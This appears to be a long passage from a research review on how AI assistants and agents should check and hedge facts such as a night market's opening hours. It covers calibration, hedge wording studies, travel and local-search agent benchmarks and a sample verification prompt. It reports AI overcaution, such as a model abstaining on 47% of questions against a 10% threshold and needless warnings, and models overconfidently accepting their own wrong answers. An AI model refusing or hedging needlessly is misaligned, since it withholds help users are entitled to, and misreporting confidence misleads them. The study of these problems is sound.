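Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an agent that estimates how much the answer to a question would improve its decision, subtracts the burden on the user, and asks only if the result is positive. In a guessing game, identifying an animal correctly earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. With a small penalty for each question, the agent scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best method that kept asking until its confidence reached a fixed level. Across all the tests, the agent matched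 or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers set the value of each correct answer, so the results don't show that an agent can work out what a stranger stands to lose.

Users also differ in how well they can cope with a mistake, so the average harm understates how badly some of them could be affected. An hour's wait on a cold pier is a nuisance for most people but could be dangerous for someone who is frail, and a missed last bus is worse for someone who can't afford a taxi.

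Guessing who is vulnerable from their age or past conversations leads to mistakes, such as needless warnings for a fit 80-year-old and none for a 30-year-old with a heart condition. It seems better to judge by the type of trip, allow for a less resilient traveller when checking takes little effort, and consider anything users choose to mention.

### What too much caution costs

If an assistant checked every café like the one in the table, users would lose an average of 1.2 minutes more per question than if it answered at once. Over a million questions, that is 20,000 hours of waiting.

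Telling users to ring when they don't need to also makes them trust the advice less. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and tells everyone to ring first, nine in ten calls will only confirm the answer it could have given. Users may reasonably stop ringing, even when a call matters, as it might before a trip to a ropeway.

Choosing checks carefully reduces some of this waste. In simulated tasks, Wang and colleagues compared two programs that had the same information. One reconsidered which check to make after each result, while the other followed a fixed policy. The adaptive program spent 33.9% less on checks and went ahead with 44% of the proposed actions, compared with 39% for the fixed one. Neither approved a harmful action by the study's main measure, although a separate measure, "raw harm", was about 7% for both.

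Language models do not reliably make these trade-offs when a prompt describes them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering even when the penalty for a wrong answer far outweighed the reward for a right one. Models can also be too cautious. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions although the threshold was only 10%. It also cites evidence that how a prompt offers abstention can matter more than the stakes, and that an explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama-3-8B answer far fewer questions. Adding "say so if you aren't sure" to a prompt could therefore make an assistant refuse more questions about cafés without making it more careful about ropeways.

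Breaking the decision into parts seems to help. In another test cited there, models chose better when they answered, estimated their confidence and weighed the expected value as separate steps. An assistant's software could do the last step, since the formula needs only a few multiplications.

Training can also change how readily a model abstains. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) rewards a model with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 9 therefore sets the threshold at 90%, and a penalty of 99 sets it at 99%. Models trained for a single penalty still do better than one model that adjusts to different penalties. That is a drawback for a general assistant, which may get questions that call for different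 penalties in the same conversation, such as one about a café and one about the last ropeway.

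## How to word the uncertainty

An assistant that gives a detail it isn't sure of has to tell the user how unsure it is. The warning has to be accurate, and the user has to understand it. A user may scroll past an accurate warning, or take seriously one that is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration, the match between an assistant's stated confidence and how often it is right, is perfect if, for every level of confidence p,

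P(the answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p.

Suppose we ask an assistant for the opening hours of 100 venues. It states its confidence in each answer as 90%, 70% or 50%, and we check the answers with the venues.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points |

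Anyone who trusts the 90% figure expects five of those 50 answers to be wrong, but 15 are. The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|.

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total, confₘ is the average confidence in the group and accₘ is the share that were right. For this assistant,

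ECE = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12,

or 12 percentage points. The ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so it doesn't show that the assistant is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 50%. Overconfidence is usually the worse fault in directions to a ropeway.

An assistant can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to check. The assistant in the table got 68 of the 100 answers right, so if it had given its confidence as 68% every time, its ECE would have been zero. Researchers use a separate measure, the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), for how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, and the assistant scored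 0.54.

Real models do better when researchers extract their confidence carefully. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts typical values between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Even then, a model that avoids errors by withholding answers loses many correct ones. In the paper's example, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% requires withholding more than half of the correct answers.

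### From the model's confidence to the user's

A model's internal confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. Its stated confidence is how sure its reply sounds, in words or numbers. The user's confidence is how likely the user thinks the answer is to be right after reading it. If two listings for the night market give different opening times, a model's internal confidence in 18:00 might be 50%. If it writes "The market opens at 18:00", the user may be 95% sure.

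Researchers can estimate a model's internal confidence by showing it its own answer, asking whether the answer is true or false, and measuring the probability it assigns to "true". That probability may be high because the model is nearly certain that a directory lists 18:00, even if it has no evidence that the directory is current.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well models' explanations convey their confidence to users. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. For people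 who read the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC was 0.59 to 0.60, and on the exam questions they mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

The researchers told the models to write explanations that sounded "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", at three lengths, and showed them to 179 of the 301 participants. People were more confident when the wording was surer, as they should be. They were also more confident when the explanations were longer, although the extra length made them no better at spotting wrong answers.

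The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate, because they knew too little to correct the model. Similarly, a user who learns only that 18:00 is doubtful still doesn't know when the market opens.

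The models in that study are old, but newer evidence also suggests that models' spontaneous hedges are a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers came with no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but the absence of a hedge was little reassurance. Hedging separated wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56, where 0.5 is chance).

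The same study included questions that left out information needed to answer them, as a question about "the Riverside night market" would if there were two Riversides. When models answered these anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time. They stated what they had assumed or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of 471 such answers. An assistant can state its assumption in one clause, such as "assuming you mean the market on the pier".

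### Four hedges for one market

With 17:00 in the blog post and 18:00 in the directory, the assistant could hedge in four ways.

| Kind of hedge | What the user reads | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "The market opens at 18:00 on Saturday." Below every reply, in small type: "AI can make mistakes." | Very little, since the same line appears below answers that are certainly right |
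| General request to verify | "The market opens at 18:00 on Saturday. Please verify before you go." | Check all the details or none of them, without knowing whom to ask |
| Probability | "I'm about 50% sure that the market opens at 18:00 on Saturday." | Decide whether the trip is worth the risk, without knowing what the other possible time is |
| Specific hedge | "The market is at the pier on Saturday 24 October 2026. A directory lists an 18:00 opening, but an undated blog post has 17:00, and I haven't checked with the organiser." | Ask the organiser one question, or arrive at 18:00, when the market should be open on either listing |

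A disclaimer that appears on every answer is equally likely to accompany a right answer and a wrong one. Its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 1, so it shouldn't change how confident anyone is in a particular opening time. The same is true of "Please verify" if the assistant adds it to everything. Such disclaimers may still teach new users that assistants make mistakes.

A percentage is informative if the assistant is well calibrated and the user understands the number. The second condition is hard to meet. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users about labels such as "85% confident". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought that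 a very confident system must already have checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. If a reply with this label made seven claims about a market, a user who read 85% as the share that was accurate would expect about six to be right but wouldn't know which one to doubt.

The specific hedge doesn't require a probability. An assistant that can't tell which listing is more reliable can still report accurately that there are two, where they came from and how old they are. A date is worth including whenever there is one, because a user who sees that the blog post is from 2023 can discount it. The assistant states the address and the day without hedging, so the user can see that only the opening time is in doubt.

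### What people do with a hedge

The most informative experiment on hedges used medical questions. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One of these groups saw no hedges, another saw hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" on half of the answers, and the third saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The table gives the estimated percentage of questions that participants answered correctly.

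| Group | All questions | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9 | 88.5 | 33.0 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8 | 90.2 | 47.8 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9 | 88.7 | 40.1 |
| No AI | 74.2 | 77.9 | 64.7 |

First-person hedges improved overall accuracy by about nine points. The smaller improvement from impersonal hedges was not statistically significant. Even with first-person hedges, people did much worse than those without AI on the questions the AI got wrong, probably because an answer on the screen discourages people from searching. An estimated 93% of the answers in the group without AI drew on the person's own internet search, compared with 19% in the group whose AI didn't hedge.

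Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Hedging still seems to have helped by making people more careful. In the first-person group, people reported searching for themselves on 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Hedges that reflected real doubt might help more, though this experiment couldn't show it. On the other hand, the AI was wrong half the time, and being careful helps less with an assistant that is usually right.

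Small changes in wording may greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people in a simulated trivia task relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% that began "I'm pretty confident it's". All the listed percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, but the drop to 4% could not. An assistant that writes "I'm not sure, maybe it's 18:00" when it is 80% sure would lead most people to ignore a time that is probably right.

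Labels had much weaker effects in Warren and colleagues' own experiment, with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons plus a sentence about confidence, or nothing. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, participants rated answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 on average and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. But participants couldn't open a source or act on the answer, so the experiment measured impressions rather than what people would do before a trip.

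Links can only partly replace a hedge. In Kim and colleagues' raw data, participants opened a link in about a third of cases, but they reported relying on their own reading of the linked sources in about two-thirds. One said that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, they assumed the answer was right. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment in which sources made people more confident in their answers, and opening the sources helped people judge when to rely on the AI. If a user doesn't open the link to an old directory, the link may mainly make 18:00 more believable.

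### Why models guess

Much of the overconfidence comes from how developers test and train models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong or blank one. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. For the night market, answering "18:00" without a caveat would score half a point on average, while reporting that the sources disagree would score nothing.

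Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its grading guide might still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing invented facts. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still gains from it when a search finds nothing conclusive.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering pays only when p is greater than t. This is the same kind of penalty that *Honesty over Accuracy* uses in training. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at a 75% threshold as two points, but their formula gives three.)

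The proposal is distinctive because it would change the established benchmarks that developers compete on, instead of adding another test of made-up facts. It also states the threshold in the question, so a model can adjust to it. But replies can still be scored only as right, wrong or "I don't know". A reply that gives both opening times and their sources fits none of these categories, although it may be the most useful one available. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the three categories are incomplete.

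Human preferences add to the problem. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Steyvers and colleagues suspect the same cause. They also suggest that once a model has written an answer, it may produce whatever explanation best fits that answer. If so, a model might hedge better by setting out what its sources contain before giving a time, though the researchers did not test this.

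*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that developers should make calibration a main target of testing and training, including for agents that must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather more evidence or ask for help. An overconfident agent will skip checks as well as word its answers with too much certainty.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the company's rules for its models around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of. The October 2025 version of the Spec already listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of errors, and the August 2026 update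 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Stating "18:00" without a hedge would break this rule if the assistant had seen both listings. A percentage and a specific hedge would both satisfy the rule, so it doesn't determine the wording by itself, and the October revision removed much of the Spec's detailed style guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. One such case is how strongly to hedge an opening time that is probably right.

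Based on Kim and colleagues' experiment, Microsoft gives designers "I am 60% confident that…" and "I'm not sure, but it seems…" as examples of wording that can reduce overreliance. It warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with a system's actual users.

### The case against hedging

Many users don't read hedges. The warning that Meta's chatbot might be inaccurate had scrolled off Thongbue Wongbandue's screen before he set out for New York. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, only 14 said they always verified its answers. About 59% thought it important to know when an AI was unsure about everyday matters such as trip planning, compared with 79% for medical advice.

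Hedges can also shift the blame. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most participants who saw hedges took them as a sign that the AI couldn't answer the question properly, but one thought their purpose was to "absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". That suspicion is fair when an assistant tells the user to verify a time that it could have checked on the organiser's page in seconds.

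The most serious objection to hedging is that it makes correct answers less useful. When the AI was right, people in the group with impersonal hedges answered 94.8% of questions correctly if it didn't hedge, but only 83.1% if it did. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in future, averaging 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges.

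Specific hedges should avoid some of these problems. They are harder to dismiss as boilerplate because they change with the answer. They give the user a specific question to ask the organiser, without casting doubt on the address or date. An assistant that names its sources and admits what it hasn't checked also takes responsibility for what it did.

This reply is plausible, but none of these experiments tested a hedge that named the doubtful detail, its source and its date. The closest is the condition in Warren and colleagues' experiment that combined source icons with a sentence about confidence. Participants rated it highest on average for helping them judge accuracy, but when confidence was low they were told only that sources were few or disagreed, not which part of the answer was in doubt.

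Some evidence counts against specific hedges. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. A specific hedge is longer than a vague one, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone raises people's confidence in an answer. Naming the directory that lists an opening time could also make the time seem more credible than it is.

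A better test would give people a real trip to plan, vary only the hedge, and record what they checked and when they arrived. If specific hedges work as intended, more people should ask the organiser about the opening time, but the number who ask whether the market is at the pier should not rise.

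## How travel and local-search agents check a place before answering

An assistant that opens the organiser's page may not need to hedge about the opening time. To do this, it has to work as an agent, a model that runs searches and other tools over several rounds and chooses each step based on the result of the last. Researchers have tested agents on finding local places and planning trips, and the agents' failures suggest what an instruction to check should specify.

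### Finding a place in a fixed set of records

Zhang and colleagues built ATLAS-Bench by taking real searches from a navigation platform's logs and having a language model add requirements, such as parking or quiet surroundings. The benchmark has 1,200 queries, 196 of which no place can satisfy. It includes 400 queries each for Chaoyang in Beijing, Huangpu in Shanghai and Dabancheng in Urumqi.

The agent has four tools to search for places, search reviews, fetch one place's reviews, and find places within a given distance. All four use a frozen database, so every agent sees the same records even if the real districts have since changed. After at most five rounds, the agent recommends up to ten places or reports that none qualifies. Another model then judges whether each recommended place meets the mandatory requirements and whether the agent disclosed any preferences the place doesn't meet.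 Its verdicts matched those of human experts on 93% of 201 recommendations.

The table gives the results for six of the 11 models.

| Model | Factually accurate answers (%) | Answerable queries with an acceptable place (%) | Places recommended per answerable query |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 95.6 | 67.3 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 90.4 | 69.0 | 1.61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 83.7 | 85.3 | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.8 | 84.7 | 3.38 |
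| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 79.1 | 76.2 | 1.88 |
| Claude-5-Sonnet | 77.7 | 80.8 | 1.82 |

GPT-6-Luna made the fewest errors but often failed to find anywhere suitable. GLM-5.3 found an acceptable place for about 180 more of the 1,004 answerable queries than GPT-6-Luna did, but nearly 200 of its 1,200 answers failed the accuracy check, compared with about 50 of GPT-6-Luna's. Part of that gap may be due to caution, because an answer that recommends nowhere makes few claims and can still count as accurate. GLM-5.3 would probably be better for someone looking for a café, but a person who asks when the last ropeway leaves would be safer with no answer than with a wrong one.

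An answer counts as "accurate" here if it agrees with what the tools returned and every record it cites belongs to the place it recommends. If the database lists a restaurant as open that closed last month, an agent that recommends it gets full credit, while one that reported the closure would be making an unsupported claim. A frozen database therefore tests how well an agent uses records, not whether the records are true. If one record in ten were out of date, an agent with a perfect score could still send one user in ten to the wrong place or at the wrong time.

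Agents were worse at recognising impossible requests when they had fewer places to choose from. On average across all the models, they correctly reported no match for 87.5% of impossible queries in Chaoyang, which has 343,916 places in the database. In Dabancheng, which has 2,270 places, they did so for 75.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents with few candidates may pick an unsuitable one instead of concluding that nothing fits. Similarly, an agent that finds only one night market near Riverside might suggest it even if it runs on Fridays and the user asked about another day.

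The researchers also varied the limit on search rounds for one model, Qwen3.8-27B without extended reasoning. Raising the limit from two rounds to five increased its success on answerable queries from 73.3% to 80.2%. Success was also 80.2% with a limit of six, 81.4% with seven and 77.9% with eight, while factual accuracy showed no upward trend. These success rates are consistent with a sample of 86 answerable queries, so the gain from two to five rounds would be only six queries. With a limit of five, the model used about two rounds on average, so a higher limit would rarely have made a difference.

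### Longer searches and whole trips

Some questions require one search to find out what to search for next. To recommend dinner near a concert, for example, an agent first has to find out where the concert is. *LocalSearchBench* (He, Yue and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 questions of this kind, written using a database of 1.35 million businesses in nine Chinese cities. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, answering 35.6% correctly. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

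For three of the best models, adding web search to the business database helped the agents find the right place, raising the share of correct answers by 8.9 percentage points on average. But the agents also made more claims that their retrieved evidence did not support, and their score for faithfulness, which measures this support, fell by 2.8 points. As in ATLAS-Bench, longer searches helped only up to a point. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 30.6% right with a limit of two rounds, 35.6% with five and 32.4% with eight.

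Annotators examined 580 of that model's failures and attributed 38.6% to erratic tool use, such as searching too little or repeating a search, and 30.9% to the lack of an explicit plan for successive searches. A clear instruction might reduce both faults.

Planning a whole trip adds transport, hotels and a budget. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents on 800 trips, 267 of which were impossible. GPT-5.6 met every condition on 46.2% of the 533 possible trips, compared with 6.6% for the median agent. GPT-5.6's main weakness was meeting needs that the traveller had not stated, such as the facilities a disabled visitor would require. It met these on 46.3% of the trips to which they applied, but met every other type of condition at least 86.7% of the time, so its low overall score doesn't show that it usually gets the schedule wrong. The flights and hotels were invented, so the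 test can't show whether an agent would notice an error in a real listing. *MAP* (2026) tests whether models can provide accurate, up-to-date information about the accessibility of real places.

*VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a frozen collection of 8,210 documents from travel sites and forums that deliberately included outdated and contradictory material. When a first search failed, agents tended to rely on memory instead of searching again, despite instructions to use the tools. All 11 models also made fewer tool calls and got a smaller share of the details right on simple trips than on complex ones. *VeriTrip* attributes this to greater reliance on memory. If that is right, agents may be especially likely to skip checking simple facts, such as when a market opens.

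*LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent notices that a detail has changed since it looked, which the tests above do not. It simulates six cities in which a restaurant may close or traffic may build up while the agent is still working. Nine models completed an average of 19.1% of 149 tasks when nothing changed, 5.7% when events overturned the original solution, and 4.0% when unrelated events happened as well. The agents did most of their searching in the first third of the available time. In about a third of the runs where the agent had looked up a fact before it changed, the agent never checked it again.

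Telling the agents what had changed helped, but they still did worse than on unchanged tasks. Three models completed 21.9% of the unchanged tasks, 16.3% when the researchers told them about the relevant events, and 7.2% when they had to discover the events themselves. The researchers chose events that would disrupt the plan, so these figures don't show how often real plans go out of date. Opening hours are unlikely to change in the minute or two it takes to answer a question about them. For the night market, the greater risk is a change between Thursday's answer and Saturday's journey.

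### A sample instruction

A verification prompt can be an instruction to the agent or a message to the user. A developer could give the following instruction to an assistant that has web search, a place database and a date tool.

1. List the details the user needs: existence, identity, address, date, hours, operating status, entry and the journey home.
2. Match the name to one place or event, using the town and address. If two still fit, ask the user which one they mean.
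3. Read the operating status, then the hours for the exact date. Treat a missing field as unknown.
4. For each detail that matters, open the page of the organisation that sets it.
5. Use the date tool for weekdays, time zones and journey times.
6. If sources disagree, prefer a current statement from the responsible source about that date. Do not count copies as extra evidence. If the conflict remains, report both versions.
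7. If a search fails, try a different query. Do not fill the gap from memory.
8. Record the source of each detail, the date on the source and the time you checked it.
9. Stop when you have settled the details, or after five rounds of searching.
10. In the reply, give the full date, name anything you could not confirm, and say who can confirm it.

Listing the details first gives the agent the explicit plan that DeepSeek-V3.2 often lacked in LocalSearchBench. The agent should still work out the answer as a whole rather than answer separate questions and paste the results together. In one example from ATLAS-Bench, Qwen3.8-Max planned a couple's day out in Beijing, first as a single request and then as seven requests for successive stages of the day. The seven replies were more detailed, but they scored 57.8% for meeting the requirements, compared with 77.8% for the single reply, and they failed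 the accuracy check. This is only one case, but it is a reason to check that the parts fit together, for instance that the last bus leaves after the user expects to go home.

The agent has to identify the place before it looks up the hours, because another branch may have different hours. It should also check the operating status before using the hours, since a record may still contain the old hours of a place that has closed.

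When sources conflict, the agent has to prefer a statement about the exact date, because an organiser's general page may list "Saturdays from 17:00" while its notice for this week gives a later start. If the organiser's own pages conflict and neither is clearly newer, the agent has to report both times or ask the organiser.

The limit of five rounds comes from the two local-search tests, whose questions were harder than finding the opening time of one market. It is a reasonable starting point, but a developer could lower it for simple questions.

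Nobody has tested this wording. A developer could do so by comparing it with "check before you answer" on questions whose answers the responsible sources have confirmed, and recording both errors and waiting time.

### Checking the night market

Suppose the user asks about the Riverside night market on Thursday 22 October 2026. The agent has already found the blog post that gives 17:00 and the directory that gives 18:00. It now follows the instruction. The results below are invented.

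| Detail | What the agent finds | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and identity | The council's events page lists one night market in this Riverside and links to its organiser | This is probably the market the user means |
| Address | The organiser's page and the council's page both give the pier | The address is settled |
| Date | The date tool gives Saturday 24 October, and the organiser lists every Saturday from 2 May to 31 October 2026 | The market should run that day |
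| Hours | The pier's place record gives 08:00; the organiser's page, updated on 12 October, gives 18:00 to 22:00 | The pier's hours are irrelevant, and the market opens at 18:00 |
| Operating status | The organiser's notices mention no cancellation at 15:10 on Thursday | The market is on, unless something changes |
| Entry and journey home | The organiser lists free entry; the bus company lists a last bus at 22:40 | The user can get in and get home |

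This takes three rounds. In the first, the agent looks up the pier's place record and the council's events page. In the second, it opens the organiser's main page, and in the third it opens the organiser's notices and the bus company's timetable. It has settled every detail it can on Thursday, so it stops there and replies:

"The Riverside night market is at the pier on Saturday 24 October 2026, from 18:00 to 22:00. I checked the organiser's page at 15:10 today. The organiser may cancel in high winds, so it's worth checking its notices before you leave. The last bus is at 22:40."

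The reply doesn't need to mention the blog post, because the organiser's page is recent and covers the date in question. If that page had given no opening time, the agent would have reported both 17:00 and 18:00 with their sources, because thinking longer about the two listings could not have shown which time was right.

Only the cancellation notice is likely to change by Saturday, and the recorded time of the check shows how old that information is. An assistant that can send reminders could open the notices again on Saturday afternoon to avoid the failure to recheck that was common in LiveGeo.

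### Why rereading an answer is not enough

The sample instruction doesn't include a request to reread the answer and make sure it is right, because rereading alone gives the model no new information about the market. Such requests are popular because they need no tools, and they catch some mistakes.

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early method meant to make self-checking more rigorous. A model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers those questions and then revises the draft. In the better versions, the model answers the questions without the draft in its context, because models tend to repeat mistakes that are in their context.

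The researchers tested this on Llama 65B, a model from 2023, by asking it for lists, such as politicians born in Boston. The share of correct names rose from 17% to 36% because the method removed names, most of them wrong. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the average number of correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. The model could not search, so if it had used this method to check the night market's hours, it would have answered "When does the market open?" from the same parameters that produced the draft. A model that had learned last year's opening time would probably have confirmed it.

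More recent work has found only a small advantage for this kind of check over simple rereading. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), the check raised the share of errors caught from 55% to 59%.

Rereading works best when the model can test its answer against conditions it has been given. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review their answers to several kinds of problem. On logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, the review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed another 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly.

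Rereading a reply could reveal that it omits the date or that the last bus leaves before the market opens, but it would not show that the organiser moved the opening time last week.

Wrong opening times are also hard to spot because they usually look reasonable. A night market, for example, could plausibly open at 17:00 or 18:00. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that when a model had to assess wrong answers, it changed 99% of those unrelated to the question but only 75% of the most plausible ones.

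Models are particularly bad at catching their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. At those odds, a model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own. Asking a different model to check the answer may therefore help, though that model might have learned the same outdated hours.

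Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared rereading with new information more directly in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*. They interrupted models partway through failed attempts at mathematics and science problems. They gave some a prompt such as "Wait, is that correct?" and others relevant information that did not give away the answer. Where the models had no apparent route to a solution, the prompt helped a little and the information helped much more. Information about an unrelated problem made little difference, so the benefit didn't come just from having more text to read.

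The models were small, and a much stronger model had written the helpful information. A real web search might return an old blog post instead, which is why the sample instruction directs the agent to the organiser. Self-checking can still help an agent decide when to look further or withhold an answer, but *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that its value for this varied between models and tasks, and that a model might fail to detect a fluent but false answer.

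### Maps and telephone calls

Some products already do part of this check. Google's Maps tool for Gemini helps with a place's identity, address and regular hours, and ChatGPT's business profiles can supply hours that the business has entered.

A phone call can settle details that aren't on any web page, such as whether a market will go ahead in high winds. Google's Ask Maps has begun to make such calls. The caller, whether a person or a program, should ask about the specific date, as in "Will the market be open this Saturday, the 24th, and from what time?", because an organiser who is asked only "What are your hours?" may give the usual ones. The caller should take the number from the organiser's own page, because scammers post fake helpline numbers elsewhere. The assistant should also report when it called, since an answer given on Thursday may no longer be right on Saturday.

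### What to ask the user

Sometimes only the user can supply the missing information, such as which market or which Saturday they mean. But they probably don't know when the market opens, or they wouldn't have asked. The agent should therefore ask the user what they mean, not ask them to confirm facts about the place, such as whether it opens at 18:00.

Misunderstanding what the user wanted was the largest single cause of the agent failures that Zhang and colleagues classified in ATLAS-Bench, accounting for 33.7% of 1,826 failures. Some of these requests may have been clear enough, so asking the user more questions might not have prevented every failure.

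*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents ask questions when they need to. It has 500 travel queries that an agent should be able to handle alone, 500 that need a conversation with a simulated user, and 100 that the agent can't complete with the tools and information it has. In the conversations, agents score higher for asking useful questions that place little burden on the user. *Trip+* (2026) also scores this skill separately, checking whether an agent chose the right type of response at each turn as well as what the response contained.

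Cheng and colleagues relied on models to decide which queries needed a conversation, which is a weakness of their test because models can overlook ambiguity. They ran two models three times each on every query. If at least four of the six runs finished without a question to the user, they counted the query as one the agent could handle alone. A query about "the Riverside market" could end up in that group because both models assumed the same Riverside. Such cases are probably rare, since human reviewers agreed with 97% of the labels they checked for that group.

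An agent should usually search before it asks the user to clarify. If only one Riverside has a night market, asking which town the user means would waste their time. If a pharmacy has two branches in the same street with different closing times, the agent should name both and ask which one the user needs. If both close at 18:00, it can give the time without asking.

When a date is ambiguous, stating the assumed date is usually enough. But if a user says "next Saturday", the agent should ask which Saturday they mean if the market they want to visit runs on only one of the two possible dates, or if the agent is about to buy a ticket.

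Booking requires more care because a mistake may be expensive to undo. Before paying or committing, the agent should show the user the branch's name and address, the weekday and full date, the time, the number of people, the price and the cancellation deadline, and say which details it could not check. The user can then catch a wrong branch or date, but their approval doesn't confirm the opening time, so the agent still has to check that before asking for approval.

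People may stop reading such messages if they see too many. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users heeded most warnings about malware and phishing, clicking through about a tenth of Firefox's and a quarter of Chrome's. But they clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about problems with a site's secure connection, compared with a third of Firefox's. One possible reason for the difference is that Firefox could remember the sites a user had accepted, so it repeated the warning less often.

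These percentages describe browser warnings and don't apply to messages about restaurant bookings. Still, an assistant that asks "Shall I go ahead?" before every search teaches users to say yes without reading. An assistant can search and compare sources without permission, and ask for confirmation only before it books, pays or cancels. If the date, branch or another detail changes after the user has approved a booking, it should ask again and state the change first.

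## When to decline and send the user to the responsible office

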